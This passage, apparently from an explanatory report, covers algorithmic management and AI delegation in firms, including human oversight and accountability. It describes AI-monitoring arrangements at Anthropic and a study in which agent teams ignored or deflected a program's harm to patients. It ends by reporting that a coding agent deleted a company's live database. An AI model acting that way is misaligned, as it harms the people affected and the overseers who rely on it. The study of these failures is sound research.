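About 64% of managers who used the tools had noticed at least one problem. The most common, reported by 28%, was that nobody was clearly accountable for a wrong decision. Some 27% couldn't follow the software's logic, and the same share thought it didn't protect workers' health well enough. Nearly 90% worked for firms with at least one safeguard, such as guidelines or audits, but the OECD says researchers still need to find out how well these work.

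### Experiments on output

Randomised experiments give better evidence than managers' opinions, and they have found both positive and negative effects. In 2019 researchers split 50 workers at an Alibaba warehouse into two groups for 15 days (Olin Blog, Washington University's business school, 2021). One group got its lists of products to collect from an algorithm and the other from a person. *The Impacts of Algorithmic Work Assignment on Fairness Perceptions and Productivity* (2022) compares the two. The algorithm group worked 16% to 18% more efficiently and thought the assignment fairer, according to *The trust-building power of task-assignment algorithms* (Delve, McGill University). Professor Bai, one of the researchers, attributes the gain to the workers' belief that the process was fair, whether or not it was. Fifteen days is too short to show whether that belief lasts.

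A larger experiment suggested the opposite. In 2023 Peru's environmental enforcement agency had a backlog of cases against firms accused of breaking the rules, and it wrote an algorithm to assign them to legal analysts. *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity* (Ferreira and Cermeño León, 2026) followed 1,405 cases and 95 analysts. The algorithm chose the cases for 56 analysts, and managers chose them for the other 39. The algorithm used each case's complexity to estimate how many days it would take, then looked for the assignments that would get the most work done in the time available without letting many cases expire.

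Analysts whose managers chose their cases finished 40% of them by the end of the year. Analysts with the algorithm's lists finished a share about 5 percentage points lower, after adjusting for differences such as experience. Fines and appeals were similar in both groups, so the first group doesn't seem to have sacrificed quality for speed.

Ferreira and Cermeño León think the managers knew which workers could handle which cases. For example, an expert might need 15 days for a complex case and 8 for a simple one, while a newcomer needs 40 and 10, with both cases due in 30 days. Both cases finish on time if the expert takes the complex one, but the complex case is late if the newcomer takes it. An algorithm that assumes 25 days for any complex case would rate the two assignments equally.

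This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. The gap between the groups just misses statistical significance (p = 0.07), and it didn't differ measurably between complex and simple cases or between experienced and inexperienced analysts. The agency also ran the algorithm in June, before it had hired 34 of the analysts being matched to cases. Running it later, with a record of each analyst's speed, might have produced better results. Managers also had fewer analysts than usual to consider, which may have made them look better than they normally would.

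The agency also used the algorithm to suggest completion dates for some cases, chosen at random. Cases with a suggested date were about 4 percentage points more likely to be finished on time, mostly where managers had assigned the work. This result is also just short of statistical significance, but it supports using software to advise on timing while managers assign the work. Managers' knowledge of each worker probably mattered less in the warehouse, where one picking list is much like another.

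Workers can also react differently to software that judges them than to software that assigns their tasks. *Janus face of artificial intelligence feedback* reports a field experiment on using AI to evaluate staff and suggest improvements. The AI's better analysis raised output, but telling employees that the feedback came from AI lowered it. A firm that cares only about output therefore has a reason not to disclose the AI's role.

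### Pay and waiting time at Uber

Uber's software decides which driver gets a trip and what the trip pays. Until 2023, a British driver's pay depended on distance and time, and Uber kept a fixed share of the fare, most recently 25%. Uber then introduced dynamic pricing, which sets the passenger's fare and the driver's pay separately for each trip, using factors that Uber only partly discloses. Binns, Stein and colleagues studied the change with a non-profit group representing gig workers in *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (2025). They used data protection law to obtain the records of 258 drivers, covering more than 1.5 million trips since 2016.

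How far pay fell depends on what counts as work. Uber counts the time from accepting a trip to dropping off the passenger. A British employment tribunal also counted the time drivers spend logged in and waiting. On Uber's definition, average hourly pay after inflation fell by 3% in the year after the change, from £37.01 to £35.91. On the tribunal's definition, it fell by 14%, from £22.20 to £19.06. Most of the loss therefore came from waiting, which Uber does not pay for. Both figures are before drivers' fuel, insurance and maintenance costs.

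Of the 114 drivers with records for the full year before and the full year after the change, 93 earned less per hour afterwards and 21 earned more. Uber's average share remained stable, as the company says, with drivers still getting 75% of the fare, but the median driver's share fell to 71%. Uber kept a larger share of expensive fares. On some trips it took over half the fare, and on others it lost money.

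Binns and colleagues also tested whether drivers could still predict their pay. They fitted a statistical model to one year's trips and tested it on another's, with a score of 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than guessing the average. The model based on 2022 scored −54 on 2023's trips, while one based on 2023 scored 0.89 on 2024's. So experience of the old system apparently misled drivers until they had learned the new one. The size of the drop is doubtful, however, because a model based on 2017 scored 0.79 on 2023's trips, which is hard to explain if everything drivers knew had become useless.

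Binns and colleagues don't claim that dynamic pricing caused all these changes. Demand and the number of drivers changed at the same time, and drivers who give their data to a campaign group may be unhappier than most. But the difference between the two definitions of work matters whatever caused the changes, because a system that optimises for revenue isn't designed to reduce a cost it doesn't count.

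### Safety and job satisfaction

Software that manages workers can protect them or put pressure on them. *The Algorithmic-Human Manager* (2026), an interview study of gig work in India, describes platforms that log drivers off after a set number of hours to keep them from driving when tired. But in food delivery, software estimates arrival times and sets targets couriers have to meet. In *When Data Becomes Judgment* (2026), couriers who can't see how the system works try to guess what it rewards and find workarounds to protect their ratings.

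PEROSH (2025), a partnership of European workplace safety institutes, reviewed 39 papers and reports from 2022 to 2024. It found that algorithmic management adds to workload and time pressure and limits workers' autonomy, whereas managers surveyed by the OECD reported more autonomy for themselves. An employee survey by the European think tank FEPS links algorithmic management to lower trust, motivation and job satisfaction, with less harm where employees have influence and management is open about its decisions. Surveys like this can't show that the software caused the dissatisfaction, since badly run firms may be more likely to buy it. They also can't show whether unhappy workers later quit.

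### Zillow's houses

Zillow, an American property website, began buying houses in 2018 through a service called Zillow Offers. It used software to estimate what a house would sell for, made the owner an offer, then renovated and resold the house. In November 2021 Zillow announced that it would close the service and cut a quarter of its staff. Michigan Public (2021) reported that the service had lost about $304 million in the third quarter, when it bought 9,680 houses and sold 3,032.

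Estimating a house's current price resembles an insurer's problem, because many similar houses have recently sold. But Zillow also had to forecast prices up to six months ahead, to allow time to renovate the house and find a buyer. ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business* reports that the company found this too hard. Chief executive Rich Barton said that "the unpredictability in forecasting home prices far exceeds what we anticipated."

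The housing market changed. American house prices rose by a record 19.9% in the year to August 2021, according to Fortune (2021), and then growth began to slow. Sales of houses priced between $250,000 and $500,000, where Zillow seems to have bought most, were 48% higher in May than a year earlier. That growth later shrank to about 3%, according to Bank of America figures in another Fortune report (2021).

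Suppose a company buys a $350,000 house and expects it to be worth about $383,000 in six months because prices have been rising at 19.9% a year. If growth slows to 5% a year, the house will be worth about $359,000, which is $24,000 less than expected. Zillow bought 6,648 more houses than it sold that quarter, and the same shortfall on each of them would total about $160 million. As with the grocery chain's orders in a heatwave, errors don't cancel out across many decisions when they all go in the same direction.

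A company that makes offers by algorithm also has to deal with sellers who may know things about their houses that the algorithm doesn't. If its offers are equally likely to be $20,000 too low, exactly right or $20,000 too high, they're right on average. But if owners reject the low ones, the company overpays by an average of $10,000 on the houses it buys. Testing the software's accuracy on all houses wouldn't reveal this.

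Managers chose how fast Zillow bought houses, so the model's errors don't explain why it owned so many. Its home-buying revenue was 531% higher than a year earlier, and it was buying three houses for each one it sold as the market cooled. Newsday's *Zillow to close its home-flipping division, lay off 25% of staff* notes that Zillow paused its buying two weeks before announcing the closure and blamed a renovation backlog caused by shortages of labour and supplies. Those shortages lengthened the time between purchase and sale, which made forecasting harder. Shareholders who sued the company also alleged that managers had added to the model's offers to win more houses. If that's true, some of the overpayment was deliberate.

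Zillow's forecast was probably a smaller mistake than its failure to cap the number of unsold houses it held, since nobody reliably predicts when a housing boom will slow. Zillow learned the exact result of each purchase, but only months later, when it had already bought thousands more houses. This delay made its buying decisions less suited to delegation than they looked, even though it made thousands of similar purchases.

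### A credit model that survived a shock

Automated lending has held up better in at least one documented case. Leonardo Gambacorta, Yiping Huang and colleagues studied a Chinese financial technology company in *How Do Machine Learning and Non-Traditional Data Affect Credit Scoring?* (2019). When the authorities tightened rules on lending outside the ordinary banking system, credit became scarcer and borrowers' finances got worse, but the company's machine-learning model still predicted losses and defaults better than traditional credit scores did. Its advantage was smaller for borrowers with a long credit history, for whom traditional scores already worked fairly well.

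One possible reason for the difference from Zillow is that a credit model can be useful even if it only ranks borrowers correctly. Suppose a shock doubles the default rate of safe borrowers from 2% to 4% and of risky ones from 10% to 20%. The model still ranks them correctly, so the lender can tighten its threshold and keep lending. Zillow needed the actual price of each house, so ranking houses correctly by value wouldn't have been enough. A lender with a correct ranking can still lose money on loans it has already made, for example if it charged the risky borrowers only enough interest to cover defaults of 10%. The study also covers only one shock, and it compares predictions rather than profits.

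### Advice and action

Newer AI agents can do many jobs, while Zillow's software did only one, so it's harder to say which decisions firms have given them. Most people who use AI for work still seem to use it for help rather than letting it act. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) surveyed 1,260 social scientists and found that 81% had tried chatbots in their research, but only 20% had adopted coding agents, which write and run analysis code themselves.

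Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, its coding agent, from October 2025 to April 2026. In a typical session, the person made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. Claude did more work per instruction for people who knew more about the subject, so expertise seems to help people delegate more.

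Among businesses that connect Claude to their own software, nearly eight in ten interactions were automated, according to eWeek's *Anthropic's AI Usage Study*, whereas just over half of conversations in the Claude app in November 2025 were collaborative. These businesses used Claude most for coding, and administrative work was also common. "Automated" here means that the user hands over a whole task with little back-and-forth. A firm that has Claude draft 1,000 replies to customers overnight has automated the drafting, but not the decision if a clerk reads each reply before sending it.

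Benzinga's *Anthropic’s Claude Study Reveals Surprising Shift in How Humans Work With AI* (2026) describes a study of about 250,000 conversations, more than half of which involved people delegating consequential tasks. The data come from users of one company's products, so they don't show what share of firms let AI agents act.

### The work Claude leads at Anthropic

The most detailed account of delegation inside a single firm is *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published by the AI company Anthropic in September 2026. It proposes ways to measure how far AI is building its own successors. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude led or collaborated on more than 90% of the work and did none of it fully autonomously.

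*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes how Anthropic measured AI's role in its model development. Anthropic drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into a hierarchy with 378 categories at the finest level. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task and how much AI contributed. A separate Claude grader then rated the tasks on a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the level just below full autonomy, the AI does most of a task from a high-level prompt and people only supervise.

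Having Claude rate Claude is a weakness, and even small errors can matter. Suppose Claude actually led 18% of the work and collaborated on 75%, and the grader put one task in ten from each group into the other. The grader would then estimate that Claude led 0.9 × 18 + 0.1 × 75, or about 24%. The same kind of error would probably have inflated February's figure too, but that figure was under 1%, so the rise is easier to trust than the exact level.

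Outside evidence is consistent with this. The evaluation group METR examined Anthropic's research for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, METR concluded that progress was about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that most of the acceleration was probably due to AI. This estimate measures speed, so it doesn't verify the 26%. METR also says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully retrace its reasoning.

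A researcher who asks Claude to find out why a training run failed has chosen the goal, even if Claude leads the work from there. Claude may be getting better at the choices along the way, though. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal Anthropic experiment in which Claude matched researchers' judgment about the next step at difficult points 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% by April 2026.

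The amount of work also limits how much people can check. About 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August, according to KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters report. Software screens every action before an agent carries it out, and it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion actions. Afterward, a second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks and passes the 50 or so most urgent to people, according to IT之家. People therefore see about one in 2,000 of the flagged transcripts, and would see almost none of the unflagged ones.

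### Which decisions firms delegated first

According to *Algorithmic management and psychosocial risks at work* (2026), algorithmic management began on gig-work platforms and later spread to logistics, retail and health care. The OECD survey found that in Europe, tools that assign and monitor work are about twice as common as tools that evaluate workers. Across all six countries surveyed, 23% of firms use software to reward good performance and 14% use it to sanction poor performance.

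How often a decision comes up and how much it costs to automate explain a lot of this. A platform matching drivers with passengers makes too many decisions for people to handle, while a firm wouldn't build software for a choice it makes once a decade. Managers whose firms had adopted none of the tools gave high cost as the main reason. But frequency can't explain why about 90% of American firms use software to evaluate workers when only 35% of European firms do, since both presumably evaluate workers about equally often.

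Ease of measurement can't explain that gap either, because a sales target is as easy to measure in one country as in another. Workers' power to object is a better explanation. The second most common reason for not adopting the tools was staff resistance in France, Germany, Italy, Spain and Japan, and a lack of skills in the United States. Labour law and management habits also differ between these countries, so the comparison doesn't prove that power is the cause. The explanation does fit Uber, where one driver told Binns and colleagues that drivers had agreed to dynamic pricing because they had no other option.

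Power explains much less about the use of AI agents. Programmers who let Claude write code are delegating their own work, not forcing a decision on someone weaker. Code suits delegation because tests quickly show whether it runs and a bad change is easy to undo. Measurability and reversibility therefore explain the spread of coding agents better than they explain the spread of software that manages people, because that software's mistakes often harm workers without appearing in the firm's accounts.

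People still make the decisions that are hardest to evaluate, even at the firms that delegate most to AI. OpenAI says in *Research acceleration* (2026) that its agents can now carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But people set the company's research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system.

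## Whether human oversight catches bad decisions

Any firm that delegates on a large scale has to choose what people will review and what they may do when something looks wrong. At Anthropic, for example, staff read only a small fraction of their agents' transcripts. Reviewers may be able to override the system by replacing its decision with their own, but this helps only if their decision is better.

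### Four forms of oversight

A person can approve each decision before it takes effect, review a sample afterwards, handle the cases that the system refers to them, or stop the system. Each requires time, independent information, authority and feedback, but in different proportions.

| Form | What the reviewer needs most | How it usually fails |
|---|---|---|
| Approving each decision | Time, and information the system didn't supply | The reviewer signs everything |
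| Reviewing samples | Results to compare the decisions with | Rare, serious mistakes don't appear in the sample |
| Handling exceptions | Authority to settle unusual cases, and a system that recognises them | The system treats an unusual case as an ordinary one |
| Stopping the system | Early warning, authority to act alone, and another way to do the work | The stop comes too late, or nobody can take over |

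If staff at the grocery chain spent ten seconds approving each of its million nightly orders, the job would fill nearly 350 eight-hour shifts. Reviewing a sample takes far less time. If 3% of orders are wrong, a random sample of 300 will usually estimate the error rate to within two percentage points. But if one order in 10,000 has a misplaced decimal point, the chain sends out about 100 such orders a night, and the sample has only a 3% chance of including one.

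Reviewing only the exceptions lets people spend their time where it seems to matter, but the system picks the cases, and it may not pass on one that nobody foresaw, such as the rumour about contaminated milk. Stopping the system works only if somebody notices the trouble early and staff can still place the orders by hand before the lorries leave. Zillow stopped buying houses, but by then it owned thousands it hadn't sold.

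### Managers who overruled a hiring test

The best evidence on overrides comes from a test that predates today's AI. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015) studied 15 firms hiring for the same kind of low-skilled service job, similar to data entry or call-centre work. The firms introduced an online test of technical skills, personality and reasoning, and an algorithm rated each applicant green, yellow or red. Managers saw the rating but could hire whomever they liked. With the test in place, 445 managers hired 91,000 people from 400,000 applicants.

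The firms introduced the test in different places at different times, which let the researchers compare workers hired with and without it. Those hired with it stayed about 25% longer. This was valuable because the jobs began with several weeks of paid training, and half the workers who left did so within 99 days.

Hoffman and colleagues counted an exception for every pair of applicants in which a manager hired the lower-rated one and not the higher-rated one. Suppose ten green applicants and ten lower-rated yellow ones compete for four jobs, and the manager hires three greens and one yellow. Seven greens lost out to that yellow, so the manager made seven exceptions. Hiring four yellows would have produced 40, the most possible, so the manager's exception rate is 7 ÷ 40, or 17.5%. The average rate in the study was 22%.

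Workers tended to leave sooner if the manager who hired them overruled the test more often. An exception rate one standard deviation higher (about 10 percentage points) went with workers leaving about 6% sooner. This is the opposite of what we would expect if managers overruled the test only when they knew something it had missed. The researchers estimate that a firm whose managers all ranked among the 10% least inclined to make exceptions would keep its workers about 15% longer than one whose managers all ranked among the 10% most inclined.

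Six of the firms recorded output per hour, for about 62,000 workers, and these records show no sign that managers accepted shorter stays in exchange for more productive workers. Some of the higher-rated applicants whom managers had passed over got a job a month or more later, which allowed a more direct comparison. Among those passed over for a red applicant, greens stayed 14% longer than the red did and yellows 12% longer. Greens passed over for a yellow stayed 4% longer than the yellow did, but that gap is too small to be sure of.

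The firms didn't assign discretion at random. The data also don't include job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant because every green one had turned the job down would seem to have overruled the test. The result still held when the researchers looked only at cases with at least as many green applicants as jobs. It may not hold for other work, since these jobs were simple and people did them alone. In Peru's environmental agency, managers knew which analyst could handle which case and did slightly better than the algorithm.

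The hiring managers rarely supervised the people they hired, so they had little chance to discover their mistakes. The firms knew how long each worker stayed, though, and Hoffman and colleagues suggest giving managers more feedback of this kind or tying their pay more closely to results.

### Why a better system makes overrides riskier

Bias and overconfidence can explain bad overrides, but so can a low error rate in the system under review. Suppose each decision has two options, and a reviewer notices 80% of the system's mistakes but also wrongly objects to 5% of its correct decisions. If the system gets 300 of 1,000 decisions wrong, the reviewer corrects 240 and spoils 35, leaving 95 errors. If the system gets only ten wrong, the same reviewer corrects eight and spoils about 50, leaving about 52 errors.

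A firm that improves its system should ask for stronger grounds before anyone overrules it, such as a written reason or a second person's agreement. Banning overrides also has a drawback. *Beyond Black Boxes* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments in which people stopped using an algorithm after seeing it make small errors and went back to worse human judgment. They were much more willing to use it when they could adjust its answers even slightly. So a firm may do better with a limited number of overrides than with none.

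Reviewers may also check a good system's decisions less carefully. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua had 181 professional recruiters judge 44 résumés with help from AI of varying quality. Recruiters with the better AI judged the applicants less accurately than those with the worse one. They spent less time and effort on each résumé and accepted more of the AI's recommendations.

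The systems in that experiment are now old, but the recruiters' behaviour has little to do with the technology, since reading carefully seems pointless when the advice is usually right. Requiring a person's approval may therefore add least protection where the system errs least, though that is no reason to buy worse software. A firm can measure the problem by planting mistakes, much as airports insert images of weapons into luggage scans. If the chain plants 20 wrong orders a week and the clerk catches six, its oversight catches about 30% of such mistakes.

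### When people add something to AI

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did about 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two working alone. The losses came mostly in decisions, while work such as writing showed more promise. According to MIT Sloan, combinations did best in tasks where people alone outperformed the AI alone, presumably because someone who knows more than the system can also tell when to ignore it.

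Those experiments predate most of the systems that firms now use. AI has since overtaken people at many more tasks, so if the same pattern holds, adding a person to a decision now makes it worse more often. The comparison is also demanding, since a firm whose staff decide alone may still gain by giving them AI.

Later work is more encouraging where the person and the AI make different mistakes. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses of about 2,100 realistic written cases. Groups that mixed medical professionals with AI models were more accurate than groups of either kind, because their errors differed and partly cancelled out. Merging human and AI predictions didn't help in the Kickstarter tournament, probably because the best investor was much less accurate than the best model, and the investor's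 errors outweighed the benefit of a different point of view.

The medical study combined diagnoses, but a manager who signs off a recommendation has already seen the system's answer. Firms can keep more of the benefit of combining judgments by having reviewers write down their own answer before they see the system's, then looking closely at the cases where the two differ. This takes longer, so it suits the shortlists better than the bread orders.

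### Advice in a hurry

Directors often have little time. Two experiments published in 2026 examined how AI advice affects people making strategic judgments. In *AI-Augmented Strategic Decision-Making Under Time Constraints* (Kanis, Mann and Stumpf-Wollersheim, 2026), 348 people with experience of strategy decisions watched the pitch videos for two Kickstarter products and were asked which would do better. One product, a water-filter bottle, had reached its funding target, shipped on time and gone on general sale. The other, a charging and storage device for power sockets, had done none of these. Some participants had only three minutes for each product, and some had a chatbot built on GPT-4o.

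| Share who picked the bottle | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| No time limit | 62% | 66% |
| Three minutes per product | 54% | 65% |

None of these differences is statistically significant. The 11-point gap among people in a hurry could still be real, but a study would need about 340 people in each group to detect a gap of that size reliably, and these groups had 105 and 71. Everyone also judged the same pair of products, so the experiment measures whether AI helps people recognise one successful water bottle.

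The study gives clearer evidence about how people used the advice. Among participants without a time limit, those with the chatbot listed pros and cons in more than twice as many categories, such as costs or market size, but wrote fewer points in each. They reported more information overload, remembered fewer of their own points and felt less ownership of the analysis. Participants with both a chatbot and a time limit felt the most rushed.

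The chatbot had no information that participants lacked, because the researchers gave it transcripts of the videos and told it to use nothing else so that it wouldn't invent facts. It could only remind people of considerations, which may be why longer lists didn't lead to better choices. By contrast, when directors receive an AI system's 40-page memo an hour before the vote, the system has information they lack and they have no time to check it.

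### A structured assistant and an open chatbot

Camuffo and colleagues tested whether a specially designed assistant would help more than an ordinary chatbot. They asked 976 people, recruited online as managers, to write a plan for a profitable start-up that would halve restaurants' food waste within five years, and then to revise it. A third revised alone, a third had GPT-4o in an ordinary chat window, and a third had a structured assistant that used the same model. The structured assistant sent each request either to an agent that proposed theories of how the business would create value or to one that coached the user in improving a theory. Two experts rated the plans from one to five without knowing which had involved AI.

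The chatbot raised the experts' ratings by about a quarter of a point compared with revising alone, and the structured assistant didn't raise them. But the writers' own estimates of their chance of success rose by 1.7 percentage points more with the chatbot than without AI, and by 3.3 points more with the structured assistant. A firm that chose between the tools by asking staff how good their plans were would have picked the structured assistant, even though it didn't improve the experts' ratings.

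Results varied with who used the assistant. It raised the 113 PhDs' estimates of success by 8.4 points but did not detectably improve their plans. Nearly two thirds of the PhDs who had the assistant asked it only one question, compared with a third of those who had the chatbot. Among the 184 people with at least ten years' experience as managers, the assistant raised the experts' ratings by 0.42 points. These managers also asked it more often to evaluate or refine their ideas.

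Camuffo and colleagues write that the experienced managers improved without becoming overconfident. They also report that this group's confidence rose by 0.39 on a seven-point scale compared with people who had no AI, though better plans may justify some of that increase. The study had only about 60 experienced managers in each condition, so the finding needs repeating before a firm relies on it. The experts' ratings are also only opinions about plans that nobody has carried out.

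### When AI agents check one another

Firms that produce more AI output than people can read will probably have AI check some of it, as Anthropic does. In *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that a team of agents can behave worse than one agent, even if each runs on a model trained to behave well. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause in *Aligning AI Teams*.

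In the main task, agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and missing a case was fatal. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average, but it couldn't do both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 people, which would bring the average cost to at least $1,445. A program that kept to the budget could treat only 14.

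The researchers gave the task either to a single agent or to a manager agent with eight programmer agents, each responsible for one part. With Mythos Preview, the most capable Anthropic model they tested, the team's program detected sepsis at a rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's program. The gap was 36 points with Claude Opus 4.7 and only about one point with the weaker Sonnet 4.6. When the task was to write a program that recommends news without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of any model, at three points. A firm therefore can't infer how a team will behave from a test of one agent, or from the team's record on a different task.

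Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. The psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané used the term in 1968 to explain why bystanders are less likely to help in an emergency when they believe others are present. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data. When they noticed that it sent sick patients home, they more often ignored the problem, explained it away or left it to another agent.

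Across all the models, the single agent caught about 24 percentage points more sepsis cases than the team. That advantage shrank to about four points after the researchers adjusted for whether any agent had tested the program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it. Another Claude model labelled these behaviours by reading the transcripts, so some labels may be wrong. Agents behaved similarly on the news task, but this behaviour explained the gap consistently for only one model.

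Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems in the whole system. A group chat helped only some models. The most reliable remedy was for the manager agent to write down the safety requirements before dividing up the work and to put one programmer agent in charge of the finished program's safety, with power to change any file. This brought the teams back to roughly the single agent's level in nearly every case. The written requirements seem to have made agents more cautious without making them test more, while the agent in charge restored testing and repair.

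"Safety" in this experiment meant catching more sepsis at greater cost, and the team was judged against whatever a single agent chose. A hospital that couldn't exceed its budget might have preferred the team's program. All the models were Anthropic's. Still, the result suggests something to check in human oversight. If a purchasing clerk, a lawyer and a finance manager all sign a supplier contract, each may assume that one of the others has read it as a whole.

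### Reviewing decisions that have no timely result

The hiring managers could have learned from their overrides, because their firms knew how long each worker had stayed. Directors who overrule an AI system on Portugal won't have comparable evidence, because the chain learns the result of only the option it takes, and only years later. Without timely correction, both the directors and the system may repeat the same mistake in Poland.

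A board that must approve the recommendation can still catch errors in the parts that people can check, such as sums and rents. One director could take charge of checking the whole case, since a board may spread responsibility as thinly as a team of agents does. But checking every figure may make the board more confident in its guess about rivals without giving it any better reason to be.

A reviewer can stop a venture without being a better forecaster than the system. If the directors cap the losses before the first Portuguese shop opens, they can later close it without agreeing on what went wrong. Setting the limit in advance also protects the firm from reviewers who are reluctant to end a venture because they approved it.

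### The practice that automation removes

Oversight depends on people with judgment, and Klein argues in the Baylor University article that automation leaves fewer of them. People acquire judgment by making decisions that matter and seeing the results. When AI takes over routine analysis, fewer people get that experience, and judgment becomes concentrated in a shrinking group of senior leaders. Klein calls this a paradox, because he thinks automation also makes human judgment more important. He advises firms to keep letting employees at every level make decisions.

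The article gives no data for this, but there is some evidence for it in medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, studied four Polish centres that had begun using AI to help find precancerous growths during colonoscopies. Before the centres adopted AI, doctors found growths in about 28% of examinations. Afterwards, in examinations without it, they found them in about 22%. Something else may have changed over the same period, so the study doesn't prove that the doctors lost skill, but the drop is what we would expect if Klein is right.

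Chess offers evidence on the other side. Camuffo and colleagues cite Gaessler and Piezunka (2023), who found that AI can replace human training partners when these are scarce, though learners then meet fewer of the peculiar mistakes that people make. They also cite Krakowski and colleagues (2023), who found that traditional human abilities lost value while skill in working with AI became a new advantage. Managers may likewise lose some abilities and gain others. But chess players learn the result of every game within hours, so these studies show what AI can teach where feedback is good.

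Practice without feedback seems to teach much less. The hiring managers in Hoffman and colleagues' study each made decisions in about 18 monthly rounds on average, and many still hurt their firms by overruling the test. Automating work of that kind may therefore reduce learning less than Klein fears. Firms could lose more learning by automating decisions with quick, clear results, which are the ones they have most reason to delegate. Nobody has shown, though, that practice at routine decisions such as ordering milk improves judgment about uncertain ones such as entering foreign markets.

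A firm can keep some of the practice fairly cheaply. The chain could have a trainee place one shop's dairy order each night before seeing the system's, then compare both with the next day's sales. In the invented figures used earlier, a person's order costs about €8 more than the system's, so doing this every night for a year would cost about €2,900. The trainee would learn faster than someone who never saw a second answer, and the shop would have someone who could take over if the chain had to stop the system.

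## Who answers for a decision an AI system made

A shop manager who orders far too much milk can explain the order to head office and take the blame. When an AI ordering agent does the same, no person chose the quantity. Accountability is the duty of an identifiable person or firm to explain a decision and bear its consequences. Philosophers have worried for two decades that nobody can fairly be held accountable for what learning machines do, but courts have mostly been more willing to hold someone responsible.

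### Too little blame and misplaced blame

The philosopher Andreas Matthias described the "responsibility gap" in a 2004 article. People normally hold a machine's maker or operator responsible because that person could foresee and control what it did. But if a machine keeps learning after it leaves the factory, its maker can't foresee its behaviour and its operator can't fully control it. Matthias thought it would be unfair to blame either. Society could either give up such machines, which he didn't expect it to do, or accept that nobody is responsible for some of what they do.

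Many commercial language models don't fit this description exactly, because vendors finish training them before release and they don't keep learning from each customer. They are still hard to predict, because nobody can check beforehand how a model will respond to every combination of instructions, documents and tools.

In 2019, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that people can take the blame for the failures of automated systems they barely controlled, which protects the systems and their makers. She called this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Her cases include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979 and the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, after which public accounts focused more on the operators' mistakes than on the automation they had to work with.

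In real cases, responsibility rarely falls on one party alone. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Uber had set the car's factory-fitted emergency braking to be off whenever its own software was driving. Prosecutors decided that the company wasn't criminally liable. They charged the safety operator, who they said was watching a television show, and she later pleaded guilty to endangerment. She could have braked, but other people had decided to make one person with a monotonous job the last safeguard.

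A recruiter at the grocery chain who signs the software's shortlist could likewise end up with her name on the rejection of 380 people whose applications she never read.

### Firms have always answered for others

Firms have never fully controlled the people who work for them, yet in many countries an employer is liable for wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. *Barings, Boeing, and Bots*, an essay on the site spinellis.gr, says that delegating to an AI agent resembles delegating to people.

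The collapse of Barings is a good test of the comparison between delegating to an AI system and delegating to an employee. The London bank failed in 1995 after Nick Leeson, a trader in Singapore, hid £827 million in losses. Leeson ran both the trading and the office that recorded the trades, and an internal audit had warned about this the year before. He went to prison, the bank's owners lost their investment, and an English court later disqualified several directors from running companies. The judge held that directors may delegate a task but still have to supervise whoever does it. The directors were at fault for the arrangement that let Leeson hide his trades, whether or not they could have foreseen the trades themselves.

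An American appeals court applied the same reasoning to a computer in *State Farm v. Bockhorst* (1972), when it held an insurer to a lapsed policy that its computer had reinstated by mistake. The court reasoned that a computer does only what its programmers tell it to do. Matthias argues that this is no longer true of machines that learn, but the result doesn't depend on it, because a firm can also be responsible for an employee whose actions it couldn't predict, as Barings was for Leeson.

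Holding the firm responsible works better for payment than for blame. A firm can compensate a customer even if nobody deserves blame, and compensation may be all the customer wants. But it leaves a legal gap, because an employer is usually liable for an employee's wrong, and software can't commit a legal wrong since it can't be careless in the way a person can. Unless a statute helps, the injured person may have to show that the firm itself was careless, which usually means looking at how somebody set the system up.

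### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes booking software for car-rental companies. On 24 April 2026, according to the AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* page, a coding agent deleted the company's live database. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6.

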